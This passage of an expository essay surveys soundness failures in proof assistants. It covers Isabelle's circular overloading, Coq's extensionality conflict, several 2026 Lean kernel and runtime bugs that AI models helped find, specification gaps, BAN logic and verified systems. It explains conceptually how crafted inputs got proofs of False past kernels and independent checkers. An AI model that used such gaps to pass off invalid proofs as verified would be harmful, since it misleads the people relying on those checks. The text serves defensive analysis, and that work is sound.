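Rosser published the contradiction in 1942, and Roger Lyndon found it independently. Quine made a temporary fix, and Hao Wang then found that the axiom for sets was missing a condition restricting its bound variables to sets too. Quine adopted this condition in the second edition. Wang also showed that the revised system is consistent if New Foundations is, and Forster notes that Randall Holmes has now proved New Foundations consistent.

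In Per Martin-Löf's type theory, a proposition is a type and its proofs are the members of that type, so a false proposition is an empty type. The first version, from 1971, had an axiom that there is a type of all types, which is a member of itself. nLab's *Burali-Forti's paradox* describes how Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from this axiom by adapting the Burali-Forti paradox. Martin-Löf dropped the axiom. In *An Intuitionistic Theory of Types*, he called the change "so drastic" that the theory no longer contained simple type theory.

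The contradiction also affects type checkers. In a language where types can depend on values, checking a type may involve running a program, and Girard's paradox yields programs that never finish. Reinhold (1989) reconstructed the paradox to argue that no algorithm can check types in such a language if it has a type of all types.

Lean and Rocq avoid Girard's paradox by arranging universes in a hierarchy. In Lean, Type is a member of Type 1, Type 1 is a member of Type 2, and so on. *Girard's paradox*, in Lean's main mathematical library, mathlib, proves that no universe with the usual rules for functions can contain itself. The proof treats the rules of such a universe as assumptions of the theorem to avoid adding a false axiom. It uses Antonius Hurkens's shorter 1995 version of the paradox, which is also in Rocq Prover's *Library Coq.Logic.Hurkens*.

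### A circular pair of definitions in Isabelle/HOL

In each of these three systems, one could identify a single principle to restrict. In other cases, a contradiction arises only when two rules are combined.

A definition ought to be safe, because it only gives a short name to something longer. In higher-order logic, a user can define a new constant by an expression that does not contain that constant, or define a new type by selecting some members of an existing type. The user must select at least one member, because every type in this logic has a member.

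Isabelle/HOL adds *overloading*, which lets one symbol have separate definitions for different types. For example, + can mean one operation on numbers and another on polynomials. Users can declare the symbol first and define it for particular types later, with other definitions in between. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, give three steps that versions before Isabelle2016 accepted:

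1. Declare a constant c that can have any type, without defining it.
2. Define a type τ whose members are True and the truth value of c. (Here c is the version of the constant whose type is "truth value".)
3. Define this c as "not all members of τ are equal".

Step 2 is allowed because τ contains at least True. If c is true, both items listed in step 2 are True, so all members of τ are equal and c is false by step 3. If c is false, τ contains True and False, so its members are not all equal and c is true by step 3. So c is true exactly when it is false, and Isabelle accepted a short proof of False.

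Neither definition causes a contradiction without the other. If c were left undefined, τ would have one member or two. If τ were defined without c, step 3 would make c true or false.

Isabelle's developers already knew that overloaded definitions could be circular. Steven Obua had found that Isabelle2005 barely checked for this. It accepted two definitions of a constant c, one for lists and one for pairs of a list and an item. The first defined the value of c for a list as the negation of its value for the pair containing the rest of the list and its first item. The second defined the value of c for a pair as its value for the list formed by putting the item back in front. For the one-item list [x], these definitions give the contradiction c[x] = not c([], x) = not c[x].

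Obua saw that unfolding the definitions must always end. No program can decide in general whether it does, so Makarius Wenzel restricted overloading to cases where one can, and Isabelle has included this check since 2007. But the check followed only dependencies between constants, so it missed the circle in the example with τ, where the type depends on c and c depends on the type. Kunčar and Popescu discovered the problem in 2014. The published description of the check also left out types, so this was a rule gap and not only a programming mistake.

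Users need types that depend on overloaded constants, although forbidding them would be simpler. For instance, one type of search tree stores its entries in order of their keys, so its definition depends on ≤, which has a different meaning for each type of key. Coq avoids the problem by passing the ordering to the type as an argument, but types in higher-order logic cannot take such arguments.

Kunčar and Popescu proved that the definitions are consistent if they meet two conditions. No two may define the same constant for the same type, and every chain of dependencies must end, including chains that pass through types. A loop such as τ → c → τ breaks the second condition, as does an endless chain through ever larger types. According to *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, the web page for the correction, the program's graph of dependencies now contains types as well as constants.

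A later machine-checked version of the consistency proof uncovered two repairable mistakes in the original, both in the treatment of variable names and substitution. *A Verified Cyclicity Checker* (2022) presents a program that detects circular definitions and a formal proof that the program is correct.

Consistency alone does not make definitions harmless, so Kunčar and Popescu also proved that one can eliminate all the definitions from a proof, leaving a proof in higher-order logic. Definitions that meet the conditions therefore add no new theorems about notions that existed before them.

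### Coq's termination check and propositional extensionality

In December 2013, users of Coq (now Rocq) discovered that its termination check conflicted with *propositional extensionality*, an axiom that many considered safe. The axiom states that equivalent propositions are equal, so "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 is prime" are the same proposition because both are true. Coq does not include the axiom, but users may add it. It holds in the usual interpretation, where a proposition is a truth value.

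Coq needs a termination check because proofs are programs. If it accepted a function defined by f(x) = f(x), a user could declare that f returns a proof of False. Coq therefore lets a recursive function call itself only on a part of its original input. A function that adds up a list is acceptable, for example, because each call works on the list without its first item.

Dénès (2014), in *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, traced the conflict to Coq's definition of "part", and translated the example for Agda, a similar proof assistant. It uses a type Empty with no members and a type Box whose members have the form wrap(f), where f is a function from Empty to Box. Such a function exists, because it never receives an input and so never has to return anything. Box therefore has a member. Read as propositions, Box and "Empty implies Box" are both true, so extensionality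 makes them equal. The proof of False then runs as follows:

1. Define a function, loop, from Box to Empty by loop(wrap(f)) = loop(f).
2. The input f on the right is a function, not a Box, but the equation between the two types allows the prover to convert it into one.
3. The check accepts the definition, because f is a part of wrap(f).
4. Applying loop to any Box gives a member of Empty, which is a proof of False.

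The computation never ends because the converted f is a Box, itself a wrapped function, which loop unwraps and converts again. The check in step 3 relied on f still being smaller than the original input after its type had changed.

Without the axiom of propositional extensionality, this argument still proves in Coq that the axiom is false, though it does not prove False. A user who never added the axiom could therefore have proved a theorem that fails in the usual interpretation. According to Kunčar and Popescu, the problem had gone unnoticed for 17 years.

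Dénès had a patch by January 2014, but said it was harder to find one that still accepted legitimate existing programs. Many useful functions inspect data whose type depends on a value, such as lists with a fixed length, and some convert part of the input to another type before the recursive call. When a conversion can change an expression's type, the corrected check in Coq 8.5 looks at the resulting type before counting the expression as smaller. In the example, the converted f no longer counts as smaller, so Coq rejects loop.

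A second conflict appeared in March 2014, involving infinite objects such as endless lists. These need a different rule because a program that builds one never finishes. Each recursive call must instead sit inside a constructor, so that the program always produces the next piece. Suppose a type Pandora has a constructor C that holds a member of False, to be computed later. Pandora implies False, because one can take out what C holds, and False implies everything, so extensionality makes the two types equal. Now define p as C(p), using this equality to convert C(p) from a member of Pandora into a member of False. The recursive call sits inside C, as the rule requires, and p is a member of False, as C requires.

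In *Propositional extensionality*, Abel (2014) reproduced this argument in Agda and added that the mechanism it used there "was never sound anyway". Dénès (2014), replying under the same title, took the result to indicate "more than just an implementation bug". Coq and Agda are separate programs, so a shared coding error is unlikely. The more probable cause is a condition missing from the rule that both implement.

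## Checks missing from proof-checking software

A checker can certify an invalid inference if its code skips part of a rule, even when the written rule is correct. Lean's kernel had such a gap in July 2026, and people found several more that summer, mostly with the help of AI models.

### How a kernel decides

In Lean and Rocq, as in Martin-Löf's type theory, a statement is a type and its proofs are members of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of a number ρ, which has the type "real number", and a proof h of ρ < 1, which has the type "ρ < 1". The kernel checks a proof by working out the type of the proof expression and comparing it with the statement.

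One of the kernel's rules covers function application. If f turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and a is a proof of P, then f(a) is a proof of Q. To check f(a), the kernel must determine which proposition f takes proofs of and which proposition a proves, then confirm that the two match.

Suppose a programmer forgets the last step, which checks that a is a proof of P. The kernel then accepts f(a) as a proof of Q, whatever a is. In arithmetic, a refutation of 0 = 1 is a function from proofs of 0 = 1 to proofs of False. If this function is applied to the number 5, which isn't a proof of anything, the kernel accepts the result as a proof of False. Omitting the check is therefore equivalent to adding an unsound rule that infers Q from "if P then Q" alone. This error is harder to find than an ordinary rule gap because the extra rule appears in no document, and a soundness proof for the written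 rules doesn't cover it.

Users rarely write proof expressions by hand. They give Lean commands called tactics, which other parts of the software turn into an expression for the kernel. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users don't need to trust that software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. For example, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) records that the automatic tactic grind could treat two forms of the same binary number as different values, which in one case led to a proof that the kernel rejected. There is no such check for a mistake in the kernel itself, unless someone also runs the proof through an independent checker.

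### The parameter that disappeared

Lean users define new types by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Such a type is called *inductive*. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a *recursor*, which expresses the type's principle of induction.

One can define a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested*, because the type Tree occurs inside another type, List. According to *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, Lean's kernel handles nested definitions by temporarily turning them into definitions of several types at once. Here it replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type, whose members are either empty or a tree followed by another member. It then checks the two types together.

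The July bug involved nested definitions in which the outer type has a *phantom* parameter. A parameter is an input to a type, as Tree is in "list of trees", and a phantom parameter is one that does not appear in the type's data. For example, each member of a type Parcel(A, n) might hold one item of type A, while the number n is only a label on the type. A second type, E, might have members that hold a Parcel(E, b). In the auxiliary type, a parcel simply holds an item of type E, so b no longer appears. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but did not check b, so it would have accepted a meaningless expression where the rules require a number.

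Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* states that a correct checker must check that an argument like b is well typed, even though the auxiliary type doesn't contain it. The kernel lacked this check, so it accepted definitions containing ill-typed arguments, and a prover could use such a definition to derive False.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False that did not involve the conjecture, and reported the bug as issue 14576. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day.

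Kumar wasn't trying to fool anyone for long with the disproof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a blog post by two people who work with proof assistants, describes it as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company. According to the post, anyone who reviewed the disproof could find the trick, as could Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped write and that has its own machine-checked proof of correctness.

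An honest user was unlikely to run into the bug. Lean's frontend, which processes ordinary source code, checks arguments like b, so it reports an error in Kumar's faulty definition before the definition reaches the kernel. Bypassing the frontend requires a *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean and can pass a definition directly to the kernel. The danger therefore comes from someone who wants their proofs accepted whether or not they are valid.

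Independent checkers are supposed to catch such proofs. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, and it did check the parameter that Lean's kernel overlooked. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof, because it didn't check the type name in projections. A *projection* is an expression that takes one component out of a record, such as the first coordinate of a point, and it includes the name of the record's type. Kumar's proof had a faulty projection in the position that Lean's kernel never inspected, and the old nanoda accepted that projection.

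Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was released a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. In de Moura's postmortem, as excerpted by Tildes, Kumar considers the timing a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. His conclusion is reasonable, though an independent kernel protects less well against someone who deliberately looks for a matching pair of bugs than against accidents. The release notes for 4.32.2 include a warning about this possibility.

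A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one, because its treatment of inductive types was a port of the official code.

### Other routes to False

Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug was that Lean's kernel checked for free variables in the bodies of definitions and theorems but not in those of *opaque* declarations, which introduce constants whose values later proofs may not look up.

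The condition is needed because a variable can stand for a proof. Someone who argues "suppose h is a proof of False" may use h only until the supposition ends. A declaration that kept h afterwards would contain a proof of False that no longer depended on any supposition.

Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel can exploit Hulin's bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such a program already has cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted, so the bug didn't create a new line of attack. Kumar's bug was more serious because exporting the proof and rechecking it separately with the official kernel did not catch it.

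In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, found with the company's internal models. One involved Lean's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, explain that under Lean's rules, no program that always finishes can answer this question correctly in every case. Lean's test therefore misses some equalities. It also isn't transitive, since it can accept that a equals b and that b equals c without accepting that a equals c.

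Missing an equality is normally harmless, because at worst the kernel rejects a valid proof. But to save time, the kernel stored its positive results by grouping equal expressions, which assumes that the equality test is an equivalence relation. If the kernel had already found a equal to b and b equal to c, all three were in one group, so it accepted a as equal to c, even though it would have rejected that equality if it had compared a and c first.

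The later answer was right, because a equals c under Lean's written rules. The problem was that the kernel could give different answers to the same question at different times. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes how a specially built input used this inconsistency to produce a recursor whose type didn't match its computation rule, and then a proof of False. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits, and nanoda rejected both. The corrected kernel stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

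Another of Selsam's reports concerned *proof irrelevance*, the principle that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Lean has this principle built in, so it has to prevent users from extracting data from proofs. For instance, one can prove "there is an even number between 1 and 5" by giving either 2 or 4. If one could extract the number from each proof, then 2 would equal 4, because the proofs are equal. Extraction is not well-defined on proofs, just as "add tops and add bottoms" is not well-defined on fractions.

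Lean's kernel has a guard against such extractions, which applies when the expression is a proof of a proposition. To decide whether something is a proposition, the kernel computes its type. Sometimes that computation got stuck, and the kernel then treated the expression as not a proposition when it should have rejected it. As a result, the kernel didn't apply the guard, and False could be proved. Nanoda also accepted this invalid proof. Lean's developers had to fix the faulty test in two places because another kernel file contained a copy of it.

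The remaining report concerned memory management and had little to do with logic. Lean's runtime, which manages memory for programs written in Lean, keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object and frees the object's memory when no references remain. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow the count, making Lean free memory still in use, and could then use the resulting corruption to prove False. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

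The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that all three routes need a deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone checking a stranger's proof but not their own.

### When the kernel is not at fault

A user can also end up with a false theorem even when the kernel makes no mistake. Lean's kernel can evaluate a function by unfolding its definition step by step, or the compiler can translate the function into machine code, which runs much faster. The native_decide tactic lets a proof use the machine code's result by adding an axiom that the result is correct.

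*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company Trail of Bits, while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new way of reviewing code, found a function for which the two methods disagree. The function extracts part of a string of text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the definition gives an empty string because nothing is there, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Together, the two evaluations prove that the piece is both empty and not empty. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

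The kernel handled this proof correctly, deriving a contradiction from a false axiom as any sound system does. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and here the list contains the one from native_decide as well as Lean's three standard axioms, so a reader who checks it will be warned. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and another contributor removed the remaining disagreement five days later.

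*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that earlier compiler bugs had also yielded proofs of False through native_decide, which requires users to trust the whole compiler. It describes a different flaw in the apply? tactic, which searches the library for a theorem that fits. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the tactic could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and the usual warning about unfinished proofs didn't appear.

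The Lean runtime had also shown weaknesses before Selsam's report. In *Who watches the watchers*, Gopinathan describes using Claude to test lean-zip, a file-compression library written in Lean with proofs of correctness. In 105 million runs on generated inputs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory overflow in the Lean runtime that affected every version to date, and a way to crash or stall lean-zip's unverified archive reader.

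### Comparing soundness records

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the life of Lean 3. Lean 4 was almost a complete rewrite, but its developers kept the old kernel and extended it to make it faster. The additions included arithmetic with very large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, and *Lean4Lean* reports that they introduced some soundness bugs.

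All three caused trouble again in 2026. Kumar's bug was in the code for nested types, and the guard on proofs failed in the code for projections. The arithmetic problem involved GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers. In August, Lean's developers stopped supporting older versions of GMP because bugs in them could lead to unsound results in rare cases. Lean's official Linux releases had been using one of those versions.

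Isabelle and Rocq have had serious bugs too. For example, Isabelle accepted circular definitions, and Rocq's termination check conflicted with propositional extensionality. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson does not gloat about the Collatz case and concedes that someone may find a monstrous new bug in Isabelle tomorrow. PVS, a proof assistant from SRI International, is hard to compare with these systems because it has no small kernel, so an error in any of its large built-in decision procedures can be a soundness bug.

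The number of soundness bugs in Lean depends heavily on what one includes. A commenter on Hacker News may be right that it is higher than for any other proof assistant, which the commenter attributed to Lean's advanced features. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 list twelve changes that followed the summer's reports. They describe five as fixes for soundness problems and one as a fix for a possible problem, and most of the others are precautions. Only two of the five affected people who used Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. So this release adds twelve, six, five or two to Lean's total. Anyone who adds up the release notes will also count Hulin's and Kumar's bugs twice, since they appear both in the patch releases and in 4.33.0.

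Even experienced users disagree about what counts as a soundness bug. In a January 2026 thread in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive, a contributor posted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that worked by sending a malformed number to the kernel. Two tools for rechecking proofs accepted it, but the contributor wasn't sure that it was a soundness bug, because the input was deliberately malformed. Kumar's proof also depended on deliberately malformed input, and Lean's developers call the flaw behind it a soundness bug. They seem right, because a kernel should reject malformed input, which someone who wants to cheat will supply.

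Bug totals also count every bug equally. Rocq's conflict with extensionality lasted 17 years, but it could produce a proof of False only if the user had added an axiom. Lean's missing parameter check could produce one without an added axiom, but it had a fix within an hour of the report.

The number of known bugs depends on how hard people look. People found most of Lean's recent bugs by having AI models examine its code, and Tristan Stérin has had Claude search for proofs of False in both Rocq and Lean. A proof assistant that nobody examines this way will have fewer known bugs, regardless of the quality of its code.

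In an October interview, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Superinteressante asked de Moura why many mathematicians distrusted OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He replied that it is valid to ask whether Lean has bugs, and that the proof, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, had passed when members of the community ran it through checkers they had built themselves.

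### Whether the theory or the program failed

De Moura concluded that the July bug was a fault in Lean's implementation, not in its theory. Considerable evidence supports the theory's soundness. In 2019 Mario Carneiro constructed a model of it in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, extended with axioms for certain very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. If the extended axioms are consistent, so are Lean's rules.

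Consistency alone would not make Lean's theorems true, since a consistent system can prove a false statement, such as that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, therefore prove a stronger result about statements involving natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, which cover a large part of ordinary mathematics. Any such statement is provable under Lean's rules exactly when its usual translation is provable in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. For example, if Lean's rules yielded a proof of the twin prime conjecture, a mathematician who accepts those set-theoretic axioms would have to accept the conjecture too.

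Both results are about rules on paper. Those rules require every argument of a type to be well typed, even one that plays no part in the data, so they don't permit Kumar's proof. A checker that followed them would have rejected it, and de Moura is therefore right that the July bug was a gap in the checker.

It is less clear that Lean has complete written rules for the area where the bug occurred. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expresses a wish for a precise theory, particularly of nested types, to replace one that amounts to "whatever the kernel accepts". Nested types are among the last parts of Lean that the lean4lean project has yet to formalise. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thread on the kernel's encoding of nested types, one participant asked whether a dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich clarified the matter. Another replied that it at least confirms that the encoding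 happens in the kernel.

If a type's members are functions from that same type to B, one can repeat Curry's argument and prove B. Every proof system that lets types be defined in terms of themselves therefore needs a *positivity* condition, which limits where a type may occur in its own definition. Researchers are still working out what the rules for nested types should be. *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean* (2026), a conference talk, argues that the conditions for nested types in both Rocq and Lean are inadequate and proposes one that is neither too lax nor too strict.

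After the July fix, Lean's kernel checked that the arguments of a nested type were well typed, but it still allowed the type being defined to appear among them with parameters other than its own. Lean's developers changed the kernel in August to reject such definitions, as the frontend already did. Without a full written rule for nested types, it is hard to say whether the earlier kernel had a checker gap or followed a looser rule that the developers then decided to tighten.

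The lack of a written rule also makes independent checkers less independent. Someone writing a new kernel who finds no specification for a feature will probably consult the official code and may copy its mistakes, as lean4lean did with nested types. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) argues that cross-checking works because a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Most of the summer's bugs support this, but nanoda and the official kernel both accepted the proof that got past the guard on propositions.

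Much now depends on these programs. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and announced in November, is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone can read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it.

### How much belongs in a kernel

Paulson accepts that any proof assistant may have bugs, but thinks Lean and Rocq make them more likely by putting too much into the kernel. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic, is a single file of about 500 lines, while Lean's fills a directory.

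HOL Light can be so small because of how it represents theorems. It is written in a dialect of the programming language ML, and "theorem" is a protected type. Only a few functions, one for each basic rule or axiom, can create a value of this type, so the rest of the system has to call them to get a theorem. Once a theorem is created, HOL Light can discard the steps that led to it.

HOL Light's kernel has no built-in inductive types or recursive functions. Other parts of HOL Light construct them from simpler notions and use the kernel's basic rules to prove that they have the expected properties. In Lean, the missing check behind the July bug allowed a proof of False. If the HOL Light code omitted a similar check, the proof of the expected properties would fail and the user would get an error message.

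According to Paulson, only systems that keep the proof as an object seem to need so much in the kernel. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Paulson's post suggested that this is because a stored proof would become enormous if it recorded every step of a long calculation. Lean and Rocq therefore let the kernel carry out calculations itself, so it has to handle recursive functions and the types they work on. HOL Light's kernel performs almost no evaluation, so the rest of the system has to justify each step of a calculation by the basic rules.

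Some participants defended the larger kernels, saying that many Rocq and Lean users want to write programs and prove things about them in the same language, and want proofs to contain runnable code. Another participant answered that hardly anyone extracts programs from proofs in practice, and that Isabelle exports programs without keeping proofs as objects. Someone else remarked that every proof assistant must do the logical work somewhere, whether or not that part is called the kernel. This is true but misses Paulson's point, because where the work happens determines whether a mistake produces an error message or a false theorem.

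A better objection is that HOL Light relies on ML to protect the type "theorem". If ML's type system or compiler were faulty, a program might be able to forge a theorem. The July case also showed a benefit of storing proofs, since anyone could run Kumar's proof through the current version of nanoda, which rejects it. When a system discards its proofs, the usual way to recheck a theorem is to run the same program again.

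A small kernel does not protect against mistakes in the rules either. For years Isabelle accepted circular definitions, for reasons unrelated to the size of its kernel. Paulson's slip with bound variables occurred in one of the most basic tests a kernel performs.

Lean already handles recursive functions outside its kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean translates them into uses of recursors before passing them to the kernel, so the kernel doesn't need a separate termination check like the one that caused trouble in Rocq. Breitner has since written lean-inductive-models, which goes further in Paulson's direction by translating inductive types into simpler ones and having the result checked. It rejected both exploits that the OpenAI agent built from the faulty equality test.

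## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a kernel with no bugs accepts a valid proof that a useless program is correct if the formal definition of "correct", called the *specification*, is loose enough. People write the specification from an informal idea of what the program should do, and the proof assistant has no access to that idea.

### Sorting lists and impossible premises

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the sorting specification mentioned earlier, "the output is in ascending order". Further requirements rule that program out, but the obvious ones still allow other wrong programs. In the table below, the input is 3, 1, 3, and each row adds a requirement to those above it.

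| Requirement on the output | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| It is in ascending order | the empty list |
| It contains every item of the input | 1, 2, 3 |
| It contains no other items | 1, 3 |
| It is as long as the input | 1, 1, 3 |

The programmer needs each item to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. When ascending order is also required, the only valid output is 1, 3, 3. The specification still sets no limit on running time, so a program can satisfy it by trying every ordering until it finds a sorted one, even though 20 different items have more than two quintillion orderings.

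The premises of a specification can be wrong too. A theorem whose premises can't all hold is *vacuously* true, whatever its conclusion, because "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program works for every list with more than 100 items, but a mistake on another line of the specification also requires the list to have fewer than 50. No such list exists, so every program meets the specification, and the proof is easy because anything follows from contradictory premises.

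*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a problem from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. The Lean version was meant to make N the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But Lean can easily prove that some smaller number is a period. For example, 0 qualifies because shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing. The premises could therefore never all be true, and a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics.

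### BAN logic and a key that everyone can read

A long argument about what a proof had established began in computer security, over the protocols by which two computers agree on a secret key. In 1989 Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, proposed a logic for analysing these protocols, which became known by their initials as BAN logic. It derives what honest participants may believe after each message. Syverson and Cervesato, in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, explain its main rules, which are roughly as follows:

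- If P receives a message encrypted with a key that P believes only P and Q share, P believes that Q once said it. The same holds for a message that Q has signed.
- If P also believes that the message is recent, P believes that Q believes it.
- If P also trusts Q on the subject, P believes it too.

Before applying the rules, an analyst rewrites each message as a list of statements. A message containing a new key K becomes "K is a good key for A and B", where "good" means that nobody except A, B and anyone they trust will ever discover K.

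Rubin and Honeyman, in a 1993 survey, describe a two-message protocol that Nessett published in 1990 as a counterexample:

1. A sends B a random number and a new key K, encrypted with A's private key.
2. B replies with another random number, encrypted with K.

Encrypting a message with A's private key amounts to signing it. B knows the message came from A because A's public key decrypts it, but everyone on the network can use that same key to read K.

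The protocol nevertheless passes a BAN logic analysis. B recognises A's signature, so B believes that A said K was a good key. The random number shows that the message is recent, so B believes that A still believes K is good. B trusts A to choose keys, so B also believes K is good. A already believes this, and on receiving a reply encrypted with K, A concludes that B does too.

Nessett blamed the logic, which can express what a participant believes but not that an outsider does not know something. Burrows and colleagues answered that Nessett's analysis had assumed that A believes K is good, although A publishes K in the first message. They granted that their formalism does not expose this inconsistency, but thought it "not beyond the wit of man to notice". Syverson defended them, arguing that BAN logic deals with trust and not with security. Burrows and colleagues had also excluded the unauthorised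 release of secrets from the scope of their original report.

This defence works for the rules, which only pass A's mistaken belief on to B. It doesn't help an engineer who took a successful analysis to mean that K was secret. That engineer had a valid derivation but misread its conclusion. This is a statement gap, and the term "good key" made the misreading likely.

Rewriting the messages can hide flaws too. Analysts leave out the unencrypted parts, since anyone could have forged them. If a protocol also broadcast K without encryption, its rewritten version would not change, and the protocol would still pass an analysis in BAN logic. Van Oorschot's *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic "failures"* traces two other apparent failures to the analysts. One had relied on unjustified trust in a server, and the other had rewritten the protocol incorrectly. Gong pointed out that even a protocol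 that nobody could run can pass, such as one in which P sends Q a third person's password that P has no way of knowing.

BAN logic did expose real flaws in several well-known protocols. But in 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack on one that Burrows and colleagues had analysed without noticing the problem. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had designed this protocol in 1978. Once A and B know each other's public keys, it has three messages:

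1. A sends B A's name and a random number, encrypted for B.
2. B returns that number with a second one, encrypted for A.
3. A returns the second number, encrypted for B.

Only A can decrypt the second message, so B concludes from the third that A is at the other end. In Lowe's attack, A starts a conversation with a dishonest user, C. C decrypts A's first message, re-encrypts it for B and sends it under A's name. B replies with the two numbers, encrypted for A. C cannot read this reply but forwards it to A, who takes it for C's answer and returns the second number, encrypted for C. C sends that number to B, who then believes that C is A. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding B's name to the second message, so that A would notice that the reply had not come from C.

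BAN logic missed the attack because it assumes that all participants are honest and follow the protocol. Its conclusions about A and B may be valid under that assumption, but C is a participant who violates it. Paulson's *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (1998) models a spy who holds the private keys of some users, so a theorem about a protocol also has to cover dishonest participants like C.

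### What theorems about verified systems leave out

Programmers have since proved much larger systems correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines what still goes wrong in three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of data consistent across several computers, and each has machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and running it under bad conditions, for example by duplicating network packets and interrupting writes to disk.

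They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. None were in the verified protocols. By comparison, of the 555 bugs they sampled from one year of reports on four unverified systems, 12 were protocol bugs.

IronFleet's specification was faulty. If a client sends a request to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and resends it, the server should recognise the repeated request and add 1 only once. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

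IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They had already known that the specification did not cover repeated requests, and their definition of "linearizability", the consistency property it was supposed to guarantee, did not include them. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Even if their definition is right, programmers who rely on the usual meaning could build faulty applications on a system whose proof is correct.

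The other faulty specification was in an example program for Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check this, but after finding that the post said "Uploaded", it checked only that the post was not empty, so the check could never fail. Chapar's developers agreed to test the photo instead.

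Most of the eleven bugs in the connecting code broke assumptions on which the proofs relied. For instance, Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat packets. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one. The theorem "if the network is reliable, the data stay consistent" remained true, but it did not apply to the network the servers used.

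Fonseca and colleagues suggest that verified protocols do so well because a bug survives in verified code only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier fails to catch it. In unverified code, the programmer's mistake alone is enough.

The test of lean-zip fits this pattern. As described earlier, Claude found no memory errors in this compression library's verified code but could crash its archive reader. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of the library's main theorems, which is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. Taken alone, this requirement is weak, because two functions that return their input unchanged would meet it. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but users also open files from strangers that other programs may have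 made.

The library has further theorems about its compression methods, but none about the archive reader. A 156-byte archive could list its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The standard program unzip first compares the listed size with the size of the file. Before the test, Gopinathan had removed all theorems and documentation from the code so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

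### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

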